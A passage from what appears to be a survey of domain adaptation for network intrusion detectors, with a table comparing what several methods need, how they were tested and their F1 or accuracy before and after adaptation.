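The studies use different data, proportions of attacks and baselines, so the gains in the table do not show how the methods rank. "Before" means the same or a comparable detector without adaptation.

| Method | What it needs from the target | Test design | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from *IDSMorph* in other detectors | Nothing | Public datasets | F1 up by 3.3 to 6.2 points |
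| HeTL and CeHTL | Unlabelled flows that include the new attacks | One NSL-KDD family to another, balanced classes | Accuracy from 0.47–0.74 to 0.88 at best |
| Wang | Unlabelled flows that include the new attacks | Gas and water systems, different attacks | Best F1 from 0.41–0.51 to 0.80–0.86 |
| DANN, tested by Layeghy and colleagues | Unlabelled flows | UNSW-NB15 and CIC-2018, both directions | F1 from 3% to 17% and from 31% to 62% |
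| DI-NIDS | Unlabelled flows | As for the DANN | F1 from 86% to 86% and from 16% to 93%, possibly for the normal class |
| PPPL, by Hashemi and Keller | Unlabelled packets and the share of attacks | Different days of CIC-IDS2017 | Average F1 from 0.07 to 0.83 |
| Full system in *IDSMorph* | A continuous supply of mostly normal traffic | 14 public datasets and a month in one organisation | At most 1 point of F1 lost between datasets, against 55 for other detectors |
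| Adversarial adaptation by Singla and colleagues | A few labelled flows | Two parts of UNSW-NB15; NSL-KDD to UNSW-NB15 | Higher accuracy than fine-tuning with equal labels |
| Fine-tuning, tested in *IDSMorph* | Labels for 5% of the data | Public datasets | Average F1 loss of 55 points without labels, still more than 34 with them |
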